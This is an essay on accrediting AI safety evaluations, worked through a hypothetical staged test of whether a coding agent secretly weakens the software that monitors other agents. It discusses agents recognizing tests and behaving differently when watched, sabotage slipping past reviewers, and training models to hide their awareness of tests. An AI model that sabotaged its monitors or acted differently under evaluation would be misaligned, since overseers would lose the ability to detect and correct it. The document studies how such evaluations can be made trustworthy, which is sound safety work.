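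## What accreditation would require of AI safety evaluations

Accreditation would require AI developers to name the decision that a staged test supports and show how closely the test resembles real work. Someone else would then have to accept or reject the evidence. A team can check a flight simulator's predictions by gradually bringing two aircraft closer together, but nobody can safely let an AI agent do serious sabotage in a real company to check whether a staged test predicted it. Developers still rely on staged tests to decide how much freedom to give an agent, and they don't need to have the tests accredited first.

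### Matching the evidence to the risk

NASA's standard sets no pass mark, and the Pentagon leaves the criteria to each accreditation plan. V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018, gives engineers a more explicit way to decide how much evidence is enough when they judge simulations of medical devices such as implants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new devices, built on V&V 40 in its 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

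In a webinar on the guidance, FDA (2024) used the example of a metal implant that might crack. The manufacturer starts with a precise question about the real world, such as whether the implant resists fatigue under the worst load it is likely to meet. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The manufacturer then describes which parts of the answer will come from the simulation and which from other evidence, such as bench tests.

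The risk of relying on the simulation depends on its influence, which is how much it counts compared with the other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is high if there is no other evidence, and lower if animal tests address the same question. To assess the consequence, FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of harm.

The same sabotage test could carry very different risks, depending on how a developer uses it. The ratings below are illustrative.

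| Use of the test | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which transcripts researchers read first | Low | Low | Low |
| Let the agent propose changes to security software, with people reviewing every change | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Let the agent make those changes with little review and no other evidence about its conduct | High | High | High |

The risk then determines how rigorous each part of the validation should be. For the number of physical samples in a bench test, FDA describes a scale from one to several to a statistically relevant number, and a medium risk could justify using several. FDA recommends that manufacturers explain why their plan would be adequate before they carry it out, and bring it to the agency for comment. Afterwards, they explain whether the results are adequate. FDA doesn't specify in the guidance how much credibility any particular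 kind of submission needs.

It also covers only simulators built from physical laws or known mechanisms, not standalone machine learning. It would exclude a simulated office in which language models play the colleagues, although the reasoning about influence and consequence still applies.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a seven-step framework that applies only to AI models supporting decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it combines the same two ratings, for influence and consequence, in a risk matrix. The developer then writes a plan for assessing the model's credibility, carries it out and documents the results. DiMe, a digital medicine society, summarizes the framework's definition of credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*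 describes the framework as a draft, and without clear evidence of a final version, it is safest to treat it as a draft in late 2026 as well. Even final FDA guidance doesn't bind companies.

The framework is for judging AI models that produce evidence. In a sabotage test, these are the language models that play the agent's colleagues and grade its conduct, and testers could usefully apply the seven steps to each of them. The steps are less useful for judging the tested agent, because the evidence is about its behavior.

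### An accreditation record for a sabotage test

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to maintain the software that monitors its other AI agents, with people reviewing only one change in ten. The company tests the agent in a copy of its codebase, where simulated colleagues assign it tasks by email. In each run, the agent learns of a reason to weaken the monitor and has a chance to do so secretly.

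The company and its numbers are invented, but the last column reflects what testers can do now.

| Field | Entry | Can the company complete it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimate how often this version of the agent secretly weakens the monitor when it has a reason and a chance, in runs of up to eight hours | Yes |
| Decision served | Whether the agent may change the monitor with one change in ten reviewed | Yes |
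| Risk | High influence, high consequence | Yes |
| Referent | Logs of the agent's real coding sessions; sabotage that testers told a model to commit | Partly: no good sample of unprompted sabotage exists |
| Acceptance criteria | The four criteria below, set before testing | Yes, though the agent would probably fail one |
| Domain of validation | Ordinary coding tasks like those in the logs | Partly: it includes no unprompted sabotage |
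| Known gaps | Simulated colleagues are too patient; the reason for sabotage is too obvious; the agent may recognize the test | Partly: some gaps are unknown, and nobody can measure all the known ones |
| Accrediting body | An official who answers for the decision, advised by outside evaluators | No: nobody has this role |
| Warning label | The text below | Yes |
| Events that end validity | A new model or more training; new tools or permissions; longer runs; publication of the test; a real case of sabotage | Yes |

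The company might set these acceptance criteria:

1. The grading catches all of 60 sabotaged changes that testers planted. This would support a detection rate of at least 95 percent.
2. The agent misrepresents its success about as often in ordinary staged tasks as in real ones, within a factor of two.
3. When the agent has to say which of two transcripts is more realistic, it chooses the staged one over the real one at least 40 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.
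4. The grading finds no sabotage in 3,200 runs. With a detection rate of 95 percent, this would support a claim of at most one sabotage in 1,000 such situations.

The first three criteria concern the test, and only the fourth concerns the agent's conduct. If the fourth were the only criterion, a test would produce a perfect result when no agent believed the staged office was real and the grading software missed all misconduct.

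The company can check the second criterion against its logs. Zhang's study of real coding sessions, which found serious misrepresentation in about 2 percent, shows that this is feasible. The third criterion is much harder to meet. Even the improved tests that Ahlqvist and colleagues built won at most about a quarter of such comparisons.

The fourth criterion may be too weak for the decision. If the agent meets 2,000 such situations a month and sabotages one in 1,000, it will sabotage about two changes a month, and reviewers who read a tenth of all changes will usually miss both. If people reviewed every change and caught 90 percent of the sabotage, about one sabotaged change would get through every five months. The company could limit the harm from a wrong test result by reviewing more changes, which may be much cheaper than making the test reliable enough to use alone.

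For a test that failed the third criterion, the warning label might read:

Nobody has compared this test's results with unprompted sabotage in real work. The agent identified the real transcript in 80 percent of comparisons, so it may have recognized many of the tests as tests. The result probably understates the rate of sabotage by an unknown amount.

Public agencies offer a model for the fields on the accrediting body and the end of validity. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a paper from Malmö University, describes how the US Coast Guard accredits simulations. The agency first decides whether a simulation suits the problem, records the intended use and sets the acceptability criteria. An accreditor then writes an assessment plan, which an accreditation authority approves. The authority can be one person or a group, but its seniority has to match the importance and risk of the use. It can accredit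 the whole simulation or add limitations.

The Coast Guard also sets thresholds for later changes. If a change exceeds them, the program's manager has to notify the authority, and a new accreditation begins. The company could treat any retraining of the agent as exceeding the thresholds, but let its engineers correct a typo in a staged email without asking anyone.

*[In]Credible Models* recommends that a simulation's assessors be independent of both its developers and the officials who want to use it. Assessors of the sabotage test would need to know how programmers work, how insiders commit sabotage, and how to test language models. AISI or METR could probably assemble such a group, but neither has the authority to decide what the company may deploy.

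### Accreditation when the referent is missing

Accreditation requires comparing a simulator with reality, but the catastrophes that matter most have never happened. Agent-based models, which simulate the combined effects of many individuals following rules, have the same problem when governments use them to study policies that nobody has tried.

*[In]Credible Models* gives the example of a city deciding, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, whether to close its schools. In the simulation, children who become too lonely may break the rules and meet elsewhere, which could cancel the benefit of the closures. The city has no data from an identical epidemic to compare this with. It appoints an epidemiologist, a sociologist and a modeling expert, who ask for a list of all the assumptions, tests of how much the results depend on them, and some evidence that the simulation behaves like the real world,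 even if the numbers can't be matched. They accredit the simulation without trying to establish that it is correct, because it should help the officials more than it misleads them once they understand its shortcomings.

That standard is reasonable for the schools but too lenient for the sabotage test. The city has other evidence, which limits the simulation's influence, and the city can watch what happens and reopen the schools. The company has little other evidence about its agent, and successful sabotage of a monitor could hide the events that would show the decision was wrong.

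Device makers sometimes replace an unavailable referent with a safer one. A metal implant can heat up in an MRI scanner, and FDA notes that it is very difficult to validate a simulation of this heating with clinical data. Manufacturers can use a bench test instead. Planted sabotage does a similar job for the company, and some developers go further by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether their methods expose it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 2026 assessment of its own models, cites its experience with adversarially designed training as part of the argument that severe hidden misalignment is somewhat unlikely. ("Misalignment" means goals or behavior that conflict with what the developer intended.)

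The substitute is weaker for an agent than for an implant. Physics connects heating on the bench to heating in a patient, but no comparable law connects instructed sabotage to sabotage that an agent chooses for itself. The planted cases can show that the grading detects instructed sabotage, but not how often the agent would attempt sabotage on its own or whether those attempts would be harder to detect.

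If a test isn't credible enough to justify less review, an accreditor could still approve it for a narrower use, such as searching for warning signs, which Anthropic gave as the purpose of its blackmail tests.

Another modest use of a simulator is to rank options. Officials can use an agent-based model to find which policy does best under a given set of assumptions, even when they don't trust its forecasts. The company could likewise compare two versions of its agent in the same staged office. But if the newer version is better at recognizing tests, it may rank as safer without being safer. An accreditor would have to check how well each version recognizes tests before accepting the ranking.

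### A test that the agent can recognize

A possible reply to this problem is that accreditors can include recognition in the calculation. Suppose the agent never commits sabotage when it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real work. If testers find no sabotage in n runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its real rate is about

r ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − p) × d)

where p is the share of runs in which the agent recognizes the test and d is the share of sabotage that the grading detects. Only the runs that the agent takes for real work count as evidence, and only if the grading would have caught the sabotage.

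With 3,200 clean runs and a detection rate of 95 percent, the upper bound on the rate of sabotage in real situations is one in 1,000 if the agent recognizes none of the tests. If it recognizes 90 percent, the bound rises to about one in 100, and the company would need about 32,000 clean runs to get back to one in 1,000. If it recognizes 99 percent, the bound for 3,200 runs is about one in ten. If it recognizes every test, clean runs can't establish a bound, however many there are.

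The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of p, and existing measures of recognition often disagree. An accreditor could use the highest credible estimate. For some recent models, that might leave almost no evidence, and refusing accreditation would then be correct.

*[In]Credible Models* cites a 1980 proposal by Schruben to judge a simulator's realism by shuffling its reports with reports from the real system and asking experts to tell them apart. In a sabotage test, human experts are the wrong judges because an agent may notice signs that they miss. The tested agent isn't an ideal judge either, since it could choose the wrong transcript on purpose. Agreement with a second model from another developer would be some protection against this.

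Once accreditation depends on a measure of how often agents recognize tests, developers also have a reason to improve their scores on it. Training an agent to stop mentioning tests would lower its stated awareness without necessarily changing what it recognizes. Cotra (2026) similarly complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether a model improved on an alignment benchmark or was trained to game it.

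Keeping part of the test secret would help, though perhaps not for every benchmark. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. When the evaluator kept the test questions and their weighting private, most benchmark scores came closer to how satisfied customers were with the products, but on a few benchmarks the gap grew. The simulation combines fixed rules with language models that play companies and regulators, and Dave and colleagues note that validating such simulations is still an open problem. They therefore offer the result as a hypothesis for others to test, which is a suitably limited intended use for a simulation that lacks a referent.

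### Models that change faster than their accreditation

Suppose a full accreditation takes three months and the company releases a new agent every two months. If each release restarted the whole process, the company would always be using an agent that nobody had finished assessing.

Some of the work would carry over, however. A new agent doesn't change whether the staged email system works or whether the simulated colleagues resemble real ones. The company would have to repeat the sabotage runs and the transcript comparison. It would also need new planted cases, because a more capable agent might commit sabotage that the old grading misses. If these checks took two weeks, the company could finish them before each release.

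Even the parts that carry over may need rechecking after a large jump in ability, because a simulated network that confined one model might not confine the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. An accreditor could also set a threshold for how much the agent's scores on security tasks can rise before it reopens the whole assessment.

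Regular reviews of a whole company are another response to rapid change. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called them much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual practice of assessing a single model at its public release. Developers use models internally before release, so an assessment at release can come too late. But a periodic review would cover many tests at once and would probably examine each one less closely.

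### False comfort

A certificate can do harm if it makes people trust a bad simulator more. *[In]Credible Models* cites a fishery model that officials wrongly considered credible. The model overestimated how fast cod reproduce, which led to overfishing and the near-collapse of the cod population in the North Atlantic.

If accreditors reject a useful simulator, decision makers lose its evidence and may rely on something worse, such as the developer's general impression of its agent. In the sabotage example, though, this error would mostly mean more hours of review for the company, while accepting a bad simulator could put a saboteur in charge of the monitor. Accreditors should therefore accept a considerable risk of rejecting a good test.

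Cotra doubts that the field is ready for audits. She thinks developers don't make structured claims that others could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

Her objection is a strong argument against a simple seal of approval for safety tests. It is weaker against the record described above, because much of that record consists of structured claims, and even a blank field is informative. A company would find it harder to present 3,200 clean runs as proof of safety if it had to write "no good sample of unprompted sabotage exists" next to its referent. Readers may still remember the word "accredited" and forget the warning. Printing the intended use and expiry conditions wherever the result appears would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

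There is also little experience to draw on. *[In]Credible Models* reports that an April 2023 search for research on accrediting agent-based models found three results, and that nobody had yet tried the paper's own framework on a real policy.

### Credible parts in an unconvincing whole

A staged workplace has many components, such as an email archive, a code repository, simulated colleagues and a grading model. The company could validate each one and still have a poor test. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, warn that acceptable errors in each component can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. They reviewed five ways of assessing credibility, including NASA's standard and the EU's rules for automated driving, and concluded that all five were designed for standalone simulators. They also criticize these methods for relying largely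 on developers' reports on their own work.

Suppose a staged office has eight components and each behaves realistically in 95 percent of runs. If their faults are independent, all eight behave realistically in only 66 percent of runs, and one fault may be enough for the agent to recognize the test. Realistic components can also be inconsistent with each other. A real email archive would look odd beside a real code repository if the emails discussed a bug that programmers had fixed a year earlier.

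Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how much each component affects the result that matters for the decision. Testers usually change one feature at a time, but the answer can depend on the starting point. For example, GPT-5.5 often took drastic actions in staged offices when three features of a scenario came together. Suppose all three were necessary. A tester who added each feature separately to an ordinary scenario would find that none of them mattered, while a tester who removed each one separately from the full combination would find that every one was decisive.

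Morris screening starts from many random combinations of features and changes each feature in turn. With 12 features and 20 starting points, it needs 20 × (12 + 1) = 260 versions of the scenario. At 50 runs per version, it takes 13,000 runs, about four times as many as the sabotage criterion requires. It can show which features have a large effect and which probably interact, but not precisely how. The assembled office would still need to be tested against real work.

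### What outside reviewers examine now

Some developers already let outsiders review their claims about sabotage. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2026) later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also asked for deeper study of evaluation awareness, which directly affects whether the tests were credible.

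Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The eight claims do not include one that the test environments are realistic enough, although the report's case against hidden misalignment relies partly on tests. The report does acknowledge that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

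In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

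In ASME's terms, the staged tests had little influence on METR's conclusion, because METR based it mostly on the models' limited abilities. As models improve, that support will weaken, and developers will have to rely more on tests of how their models behave. Those tests will need much better validation than they have now.

The October review wasn't an assessment of the test environments. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

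METR got much more access for two publications in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. An accreditation record could include the same disclosure, since a realistic copy of a company's codebase would contain many secrets. But outside readers would still have to trust the accreditor's judgment of evidence they couldn't check.

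Other proposals deal mainly with the evaluators or with particular kinds of simulator. Dave and colleagues mention that a group of outside evaluators proposed minimum conditions in 2025 for access to models, pay that depends on results, and withdrawal over conflicts of interest. These make an evaluator more independent, but an independent evaluator can still use an unrealistic test. The ladder that Oefinger and colleagues proposed for world models does assess the simulator, but they wrote it for robots and vehicles, whose real failures are easier to collect than an agent's secret sabotage.

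The law is also moving toward outside checks. Dave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardized protocols. A standard protocol makes results easier to compare, but every developer could follow it and get the same misleading result. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

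An audit of a developer may not assess its simulators. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and reported the results accurately, without checking whether a simulated office resembled a real one. Checking the environment can also reveal more basic faults, such as the open internet connection behind the break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Auditors could start in 2028 by checking for such faults and whether the company has ever compared its simulated tasks with its logs of real work.
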